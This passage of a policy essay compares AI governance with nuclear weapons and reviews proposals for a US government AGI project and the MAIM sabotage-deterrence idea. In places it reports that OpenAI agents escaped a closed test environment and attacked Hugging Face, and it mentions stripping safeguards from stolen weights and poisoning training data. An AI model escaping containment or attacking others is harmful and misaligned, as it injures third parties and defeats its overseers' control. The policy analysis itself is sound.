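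The bomb also gave the United States less dominance than people assume. The country had a nuclear monopoly for four years but could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. If AI gives no decisive advantage either, developing it first would not end the competition, and the government would do better to keep a moderate lead for a long time than to stake everything on being first.

Whether states should race depends on what happens if they all do. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares two games from Cold War strategy. Suppose that two states each choose to race or to slow down. Ranked from best to worst for one of them, the outcomes are:

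Prisoner's dilemma: race alone > both slow down > both race > slow down alone

Chicken: race alone > both slow down > slow down alone > both race

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. In Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other, a state that is certain its rival won't slow down does better to slow down itself, because otherwise they crash. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma, while Kluth thinks AI looks more like Chicken. The disagreement is about how likely a joint race is to end in catastrophe. An official who thinks it very likely can't justify racing just because China does. Both games leave out the danger that a single racer loses control of its own system.

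Most scholars in Hatz's review don't regard competition in AI as an arms race, because most AI is not a weapon, though they see arms-race dynamics in its military uses. They still see dangers in any close technology race. In one model, by Stafford and colleagues in 2022, spending on safety can even raise the risk if it encourages a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner.

A government can also misread its rival, just as the United States overestimated the German bomb program. China is a real competitor in AI, but it may not be competing in the way Americans imagine. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that Beijing has copied the Manhattan Project's investment in talent and steady research funding, which the United States risks neglecting. Chessen and Martell doubt that America would beat China at state-led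 construction. They report that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. If the nuclear race is the wrong model, researchers, power plants and good intelligence about Chinese AI matter more than a crash program.

### Chips and uranium

The two technologies are most alike in their dependence on physical inputs that few countries can make: fissile material for bombs and advanced chips for frontier models. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Several proposals rely on this bottleneck. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modeled on President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan of 1953, would have member states regulate AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict non-members' access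 to essential inputs. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would let only countries with adequate regulation have powerful chips.

The table compares the material for a bomb with chips and with the weights of a finished model.

| | Uranium or plutonium for bombs | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Yes, it is radioactive and countable | With more difficulty | A copy looks like any other computer file |
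| Does each new unit need more of it? | Yes, for every bomb | For each training run, and to run the model | No, copying is almost free |
| Is there a line between peaceful and military use? | Yes, power stations can run without bomb-grade material | No | No |
| Who has it? | Mostly states | Mostly companies | Companies, and anyone after an open release |

The most important difference is that an AI model can be copied once it has been trained, whereas each additional bomb requires more fissile material. Training a frontier model takes an enormous stock of chips, but anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy on far fewer and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Export controls can therefore delay a rival's training and limit how many copies it runs, but they can't reverse a model's spread. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study is the main work on controlling AI through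 hardware, accept these limits and borrow only the general idea of controlling an input, according to Hatz.

Opinions differ on how well inspection could work. Mauricio Baker argues in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that checking compliance may be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former nuclear war planner who defends the comparison concedes that "AI has no plutonium" but still recommends chip controls. Both positions are reasonable if the aim is to slow the spread of dangerous models, though neither offers a way to stop it altogether.

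Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" may also overestimate how much inspectors limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. The *Foreign Affairs* critique attributes much of this restraint to pressure, force and cost. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programs under intense American pressure, Israel bombed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still built it. An AI agency without the backing of great powers would be weaker than the IAEA.

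Where states cannot control AI through a bottleneck, they can still agree on how to behave. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require governments to give notice of AI accidents or large training runs. Governments would also have to prepare hospitals and power companies for attackers who already have capable models.

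### Secrecy and deterrence

In 2022, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the Soviet spying at Los Alamos that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build powerful AI. He reasoned that key ideas would leak, so rivals would stay close behind and little time would remain for the research.

Stealing model weights could also help a thief more than stealing nuclear secrets did. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and plants, whereas stolen weights are a finished product. Chessen and Martell expect attempts to keep knowledge about AGI secret to fail and to hold back American research as well. These points favor guarding the weights closely without trying to classify the whole field. Zaidi and Dafoe emphasize that secrecy also damages deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation requires.

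Deterrence is harder to apply to AI. Some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, and Townhall's author agrees. The United States and China each depend on data centers that the other could attack. But a government can count missiles and watch for a launch, while a dangerous advance inside a data center may look like ordinary computing. A state might not know when to carry out its threat, or might carry it out by mistake.

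Nuclear deterrence may owe a lot to luck. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how large the Soviet nuclear force there was, and a Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the *Foreign Affairs* critique, takes its headline from the warning that luck can run out.

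Sharing safety technology is a more modest precedent. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an equivalent for AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such exchanges in 2024 and found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. AI safeguards may be hard to share for the same reason.

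### Accidents, misuse and the power to release a model

AI and nuclear weapons could both kill very large numbers of people, but probably in different ways. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), considers nuclear winter a better comparison than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, harm spreads unpredictably from one system to another, as it might if AI disrupted the flow of reliable information.

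In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026), a political scientist who specializes in nuclear weapons, compares how people control those weapons with how they control AI. She finds the comparison most useful where it shows a safeguard that AI lacks. The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise decide whether to release models that people could later misuse to harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company executives answer to investors. Gibbons concludes that decisions of this size need oversight and rules that apply to every developer.

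A launch order and a product release are less alike than this suggests, since most releases do no serious harm and many do good. But her point about accountability would hold for any private decision that put millions of strangers at risk. Townhall's author, who likes the nuclear comparison much better than she does, arrives at similar rules: a named person who is accountable, consent from two people where harm is irreversible, and legal power to shut a system down.

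Gibbons next discusses surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Soldiers guard the weapons, and technical systems prevent unauthorized use. AI companies, in contrast, earn money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. They can also fail to contain their models during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In her War on the Rocks article, Gibbons calls for more secure test environments, strict limits on AI that improves itself and, where necessary, delays in releasing more capable models.

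If AI can't have the surety of a warhead, the rules for nuclear power and aviation may be more useful than those for weapons. Some of these rules require operators to show that risks stay below a fixed limit before proceeding, and to report accidents and near misses. The writers on domestic safety covered in Hatz's review are fairly optimistic about adapting such rules. Chessen and Martell are wary of the nuclear label. They count only 11 deaths from American nuclear power in 70 years, yet the industry lost public trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb.

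Gibbons also objects to framing AI policy as a Manhattan Project. She recalls that signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt became Einstein's greatest regret. She wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers of AI, and a race would take that time away. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also put domestic rules ahead of international ones and consider them the harder task.

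### A general-purpose technology or a weapon

AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has uses throughout the economy, as electricity does. This is the most serious objection to the nuclear comparison, because it challenges the idea that a country wins by building AGI first. A state can benefit from a nuclear weapon without ever using it, whereas the benefits of electricity come from its use in factories, offices and homes.

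Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, base their argument on this difference. They reject the belief that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" that gives a country a decisive advantage just by existing. They rely on Ding's claim that a country's strength depends mainly on how well it spreads a technology through its economy and society. The country that invents AGI could therefore fall behind one that uses it better. A secret military program would make this more likely, because it would keep the technology from the firms, schools and agencies that have to learn to use it. People would also distrust a system that a few officials had developed in secret.

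The structure of the industry supports them. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that took over AI would disrupt products that much of the economy already depends on, a problem the Army did not face in 1942.

Chessen and Martell instead recommend a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. It would fund AI education, safety research and energy, and help small businesses adopt AI as agricultural extension offices help farmers. Their objection to the Manhattan Project model is stronger than their choice of Apollo, because Apollo also had one goal and one customer, and its benefits to the wider economy were by-products. A program to spread AI would need to make adoption its main purpose.

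The objection also doesn't cover every ability of a general-purpose model. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, whoever has it first can break into systems until their owners find and fix the flaws. During that period the model works much like a stock of weapons, and releasing it to everyone at once would help attackers before defenders were ready. For this reason, Anthropic initially shared a Mythos model with a limited group of trusted organizations in 2026 so that they could fix weaknesses. Help with designing a biological weapon is a harder case, because people can't be protected against such a weapon as quickly as software can be patched.

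Even in the software example, AI differs from the bomb, because a model that helps attackers find flaws can also help owners find them. Permanent secrecy would waste this defensive benefit, while immediate release could let attackers exploit flaws before owners fixed them. The sensible policy is to give access in stages, starting with the people who maintain the most important systems. The objection that AI is general-purpose is therefore a good argument against treating AGI as a single secret weapon, but not against temporarily restricting particular abilities. To apply such restrictions, officials would have to learn what a model can do before its developer releases it.

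## 2023 to 2025: the proposals for a government-led AGI project

In May 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, proposed that the government build powerful AI models itself so that officials could learn what they can do before their release. He made the proposal first in Politico and then in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Within two years, the idea had become a formal recommendation to Congress, and its main purpose had changed from studying dangerous models to beating China.

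### Hammond's project for AI safety

Hammond thought the government had little time. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for a weak form of AGI from about 2040 to 2026 within two years, and he doubted that the usual consultations between agencies could keep up. His project would have five functions:

- Coordination. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules, which would restrain the race between them.
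- Secure data centers. The government would own them and disconnect them from all outside networks (an "air gap"), so that a model could not escape onto the internet.
- Compulsory safety research. The companies would have to work together on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities.
- Access for outsiders. Academic researchers could study the inner workings of large models, which companies rarely allowed.
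- A government cloud. Agencies could train their own models without exposing sensitive data, and the state would depend less on a few corporations.

He proposed sorting research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could freely extend existing models. To build a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, a company would have to disclose its plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights secret. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centers. Officials might set the tier by the amount of computing power used in training, and lower the threshold if someone discovered a more efficient way to train.

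Hammond wanted the government to train models far beyond what companies could justify commercially, including some it had reason to think dangerous, because he saw no other way to learn about their abilities years in advance. He did not want to slow AI down, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had aimed to master atomic weapons rather than delay them. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, since GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train.

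His plan works only if the government can outspend the companies, so the budget is now its weakest part. By 2026, several billion dollars would have been far too little. The case for the air gap is stronger now that models have escaped from their test environments.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Project*, an essay in his series Situational Awareness. He forecasts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", although he also calls such a project the only sane option.

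He begins by forecasting very fast progress. By 2025 or 2026, AI would outdo people with doctorates in raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, developers would train models on clusters of chips worth more than $100 billion, and AI would start to widely automate software engineering and other office jobs. AI would then speed up progress further by doing AI research itself (an "intelligence explosion"), and superintelligence would arrive by 2030. METR's study of Anthropic is consistent with the early part of this forecast, but the intelligence explosion remains an extrapolation.

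His next premise is that superintelligence will decide wars. He expects the entire American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s and thinks a lead of a few months could settle a conflict. This is also a forecast, but it depends on a historical analogy, because he compares AGI to nuclear weapons rather than the internet. The analogy supports his premise less than he suggests, because the United States could not impose the Baruch Plan even when it had a nuclear monopoly.

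Aschenbrenner sees several reasons not to leave the work to companies if both forecasts are right. One is that Chinese spies could steal the model weights, and he thinks a private company probably can't defend itself against a state that makes the theft its top priority. Investigators can check part of this claim because it concerns present conditions.

He also objects to letting a chief executive command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders more than the special boards of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was writing a few months after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. His greater trust in public institutions is a political judgment based on their record in the United States.

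Finally, he expects competition to push companies to neglect safety. Whoever controlled a merged project could delay a training run by three months if the tests looked bad, but a company that delayed alone would fall behind its rivals. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

The prediction requires both forecasts to come true, the US government to accept at least one of the reasons for control, and the government to act by 2028. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities and calls the project inevitable.

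He uses two more analogies to argue that Washington will wake up suddenly. In late February 2020 few people in power took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Szilard's warnings about an atomic bomb also met with disbelief until experiments persuaded other physicists. These cases show that the government can respond dramatically to a threat it has ignored, but not that it will take control of an existing industry. Much of the money in 2020 went to households and businesses, and there was no atomic industry to take over in 1942.

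Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it moves from government involvement to a single project. He doesn't expect literal nationalization, though he doesn't rule it out. He imagines a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, or a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. These forms of soft nationalization differ so much that his prediction would be easy to fulfill. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competed for contracts as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, the government would be deeply involved, but there would be no common chain of command and nobody could delay the whole effort for safety. This is the loosest arrangement and the most likely, and it would bring the fewest of the benefits he claims.

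He expects the government to be late and clumsy, isn't confident that it would handle the dangers well, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize such a project. To avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders. He also wants allies to take part, as Britain did under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, and would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

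Aschenbrenner has since become an investor, and his fund, named after his essays, bets on the growth of AI. He now profits when other investors come to share his view, which is a reason to treat his later forecasts with more caution.

### The commission's recommendation to Congress

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a national AGI project. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations and put the AGI project first among the ten that the Commission considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report.

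In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, the USCC asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of its two suggestions for supporting the program is broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally grants money one year at a time, and a company that can count on payment for several years can invest much more in new plants.

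The other is a "DX rating" for goods that AI depends on. DX is the higher of two priority levels in a system that lets the government move ahead of other buyers. A manufacturer of electrical transformers, for example, would have to fill a DX order before its commercial orders and lower-rated military orders.

The Commission is less clear about the goal than about the means. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The first part matches how most people use the term, but the second describes superintelligence. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely points out that nobody could tell from this definition when the program had succeeded, which would be a problem for officials who have to write contracts.

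Lovely also found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends racing to it. The technology chapter covers AI in general, including Chinese subsidies, Huawei's chips and military uses. It finds that the United States leads in most of the ingredients of AI and that China has had "mixed success". According to one estimate in the chapter, Chinese manufacturers are about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

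These findings could justify tighter export controls, but they don't show why the government should direct the building of AGI when American companies already lead. Some of the evidence counts against state direction. The chapter describes China's state-led innovation system as inefficient and quotes researchers who found that most of the country's government investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions".

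Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely found no evidence for this claim in the report, though he doesn't claim to know it is false. He cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which set a target of one trillion yuan for the industry's size. That target suggests ordinary industrial growth more than an attempt to build a technology that would overturn the balance of power.

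Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a better argument in an interview with Axios (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Like the fear of a German bomb, this argument can justify starting a project before anyone has proof of what the rival is doing, but it doesn't show how much to spend or when to stop.

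When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the US government have it than the Chinese. His reply did not address whether AGI's owner could control it. The Commission had left the design of the project to the executive branch, and Kuiken assumed it would consist of contracts with AI companies. The recommendation includes no technical plan or cost estimate.

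USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper by researchers at the Commission, describes a different contest, in which China's advantage is linked to its open models and its factories. Open models reduce the computing power that a factory needs to use AI, so Chinese firms can collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. An American AGI project would do little to counter this unless AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

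### A cluster on a military base

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, addressed a memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, to the president. The memo recommends pursuing AGI through several parallel "moonshots" instead of one big program, on the grounds that AGI depends on more than hardware and that the government could afford more than one attempt.

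One proposed project would be a large cluster of AI chips on a military base near Washington. A general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine program, and the president's AI adviser would oversee it. The base would give agencies ready access to AGI and allow fast construction, because the military could speed up permits. The memo proposing the project also asks for an infrastructure bank and for plans to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that an enemy had turned into weapons.

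The parallel attempts resemble the Manhattan Project's decision to pursue several ways of making bomb material at once. In 1942, each method had a defined product and its own engineering problems. But the memo does not name different methods of building AGI, so readers can't tell whether several programs would try different methods or repeat the same one.

To get started quickly, the president would appoint a steering committee for six months, modeled on the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create in 1940. The 1940 committee is a poor example of speed, because Bush needed another 16 months to bring Roosevelt a convincing case for a bomb.

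Unlike the Commission's report, the memo names two Beijing institutes that openly aim to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. This weakens Lovely's criticism a little, because it shows that China has the ambition, though not that the Chinese government has started a crash program.

### Gladstone's investigation of security

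If Chinese spies can take whatever American developers build, a national project would also speed up China's work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, spent a year studying this problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on their interviews with more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. In November 2024 they also inspected a data center with former special forces soldiers.

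One of the soldiers estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the site. The data center's security chief said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion. They add that cheap alterations would block the simplest forms of the attack. Dependence on foreign parts would take years to fix. Much of the electrical equipment contains Chinese components, and a single Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running when the servers are off.

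They found the AI companies vulnerable too. Aschenbrenner had criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking information. Another former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them unnoticed. He said that managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them, and he did not know whether they had fixed them since.

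Outsiders can't check much of this. Most of the sources are anonymous, the published version has long redactions, and one visit can't establish the condition of other data centers. The boldest claim is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer. Harris and Harris support it with the opinions of former officials and with public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets. Those cases show that Chinese firms and spies try to steal secrets and sometimes succeed, but not that every developer is compromised. The evidence justifies better security, but it doesn't justify assuming, as Harris and Harris do, that China already knows all the American developers' algorithms.

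Moving the work into a government facility would not solve the security problem by itself. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at leading developers were born abroad, many of them in China. Harris and Harris report that Chinese intelligence pressures such researchers through their relatives at home, and they recommend strict vetting and constant monitoring. They admit that this would slow research, run into constitutional limits and exclude some of the best people. Strict security can also fail, as it did at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union.

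### How much money a national project would add

Hammond put the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about 30 times that in capital spending for 2026 alone, or about $725 billion as of their first-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware. Capital spending covers data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

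Share of GDP is a fairer measure of national effort than inflation-adjusted cost, which makes the bomb look cheap because the American economy has grown so much since the 1940s. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* starts from peak spending of 0.4% of GDP on the bomb project and 0.8% on NASA during the Apollo program. The NASA figure is higher than the 0.4% that Levin and Maas gave for Apollo because it covers the whole agency. Epoch's dollar amounts imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion.

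| | Amount per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb project's peak share, applied to today's economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share, applied to today's economy | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies' first plans for 2026 | $725 billion | 2.4% |

The companies' planned spending is thus about six times that of a modern Manhattan Project. The comparison overstates what they spend on building frontier models, since much of the money pays for serving customers, data centers abroad and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. But even if only a sixth of the money went to frontier AI, that would match the Manhattan Project at its peak.

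Epoch also estimates how large a model the state could train. It assumes NASA's peak share, $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. An H100, an Nvidia chip, performs about 2.2 × 10^10 calculations per second for each dollar it costs, and a training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives a rough result:

7.32 × 10^11 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^29 calculations

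Epoch's own estimate is slightly lower, at 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch says this is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run, but by its own figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it is nearly 6,000 times. If the government spent the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project, it would have half the money and could afford a run about 2,900 times as large as GPT-4's.

Epoch calculated that the larger run would come about two years ahead of the existing trend. Two years would matter a great deal if AGI gave its first owner a decisive advantage, but much less if rivals could catch up. The $732 billion that Epoch spread over three years is close to what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and electricity, but private investors are already paying for much of this.

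### What a government could add besides money

The companies divide the chips they buy among rival models and millions of customers. If four developers had equal stocks, a merged project could train a model on four times as many chips as any one of them has, without buying more. This would leave fewer chips to serve customers, because a chip can't train the new model and answer their questions at the same time.

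A DX rating would do less for the supply of chips, because it changes which customer a manufacturer serves first without increasing how much the manufacturer can make. The government could order Nvidia, an American company, to deliver to the project before anyone else. But USCC itself notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the advanced chips that American firms design, and an American priority rating has no legal force in Taiwan.

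Expanding the electricity supply may be a better use of federal authority than leading an AGI project. China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project, and money alone can't make a local authority approve a power line sooner. The government can offer military land, shorten federal reviews and give data centers priority for scarce transformers, whether the data centers are private or its own. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's 2025 AI program, likewise left the race to AGI to private companies, although it was described in the language of the Manhattan Project.

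The government can protect AI developers in ways that no company can. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to break in, and only a government can threaten to retaliate against another state. Harris and Harris want the government to send developers regular warnings and have the NSA work directly with them. They recommend starting such measures even if no national project follows.

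The government could also use the law to make companies do what they won't do voluntarily. Hammond's plan depended on compelling rivals to disclose their plans and test dangerous models in secure facilities. Companies that agree among themselves to delay a model may violate antitrust law, so the government can grant them an exemption. A government that used these powers well would know more about the technology and could act on what it learned, even if it never trained a frontier model.

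Pooling the companies' chips would require a merger or something close to it, unlike faster permits, better intelligence and compulsory tests. The proposals are least detailed on this point. The Commission left the matter to the executive branch. The Special Competitive Studies Project listed "the nationalization issue" among the things for the government to clarify. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner called the details "a story for another day".

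## 2025: the case against a government race to AGI, and the alternatives

Most critics of a national AGI project accept its advocates' premise that superintelligence could let one state impose its will on all the others. Chessen and Martell, who expect AI's benefits to come from wide use, are an exception. The other critics argue that the prospect of such power would give rival states good reason to attack the project and give its leaders good reason to rush. They also doubt that anyone in the United States could restrain those leaders.

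### Whether rivals would let the project finish

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that China would not wait for an American project to succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The three describe a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily watch, where many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that Beijing would want to stop the project because its success would put China at the mercy of the United States, and China would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system.

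The desert compound is their own example; the USCC recommendation they criticize doesn't include one. But a large cluster would be easy to spot anywhere, including on the military base near Washington that Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had proposed as a site two months earlier.

Governments have considered such an attack more often than they have carried one out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

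Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because the players weren't risking their own cities.

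A better reply to the critics is that nuclear deterrence might survive superintelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligent AI. If he is right, China could tolerate an American lead, but the United States could also tolerate a Chinese one, which would remove the main argument for a crash program.

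### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have led to its own ruin. Under MAIM, each state watches for a foreign project that could give its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. If it finds one, it can respond with increasing force:

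1. Espionage. Spies read developers' messages to learn what they are training. One unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone may be enough.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs are hard to predict anyway, so the victim may blame bad luck. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment.
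3. Open cyberattacks. Hackers disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centers, which current defenses can't protect from hypersonic missiles.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every government knows that its rivals can do this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation and needs no treaty, but they suggest ways to make it more stable.

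Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an understanding that nobody will fortify data centers, modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In that treaty, the superpowers limited their missile defenses because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that burying a data center would work. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

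But a nuclear power can wait for proof of an attack and then retaliate with its surviving weapons. Sabotage of an AI project has to come before the project succeeds, because a state with a decisive lead could defend itself. A government would therefore have to act on a forecast of what a rival's project was about to produce.

Governments might have to make this forecast very quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the greatest danger is AI taking over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a rival would make a year's progress in about 37 days. Foreign officials would have to notice, agree on what was happening and organize an attack within weeks. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, to estimate how much AI had accelerated its research.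 A government that attacked earlier to be safe might destroy a project that would never have become dangerous.

MAIM also requires rivals to be able to monitor and damage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think both conditions probably hold while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. They also note the awkward requirement that security at the leading developers be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence agencies. If the government followed the security advice of Harris and Harris, American models would be safer from theft, but MAIM would be less reliable.

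In a 2016 model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that racing teams may neglect safety more when they know about each other's progress. MAIM relies on this knowledge, so for it to make the race safer, the threat of sabotage would have to restrain the teams more than the knowledge encouraged them to hurry.

Limiting the damage would also be hard. A data center that trains models may also serve hospitals and banks, and an attack on its power plant could cut off a city's electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote places, telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and allowing inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. They suggest that an AI could inspect the code on site and report only whether the owner was complying, so that no human inspector learned the owner's secrets.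 They consider this speculative but increasingly plausible.

MAIM is more convincing as a description of how vulnerable AI projects are than as a prediction that governments and companies will hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that companies have started several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence, so the possibility of sabotage had not deterred them. Perhaps foreign governments don't yet find these projects threatening enough to sabotage. But in that case nobody knows what would make them act, and that uncertainty weakens deterrence.

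To rely on MAIM, the United States would need spies who understand AI research, and hackers who could sabotage a single training run without causing a blackout. It would also need people who could tell whether a failed run at an American company was an accident or a Chinese attack.

### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid to race.

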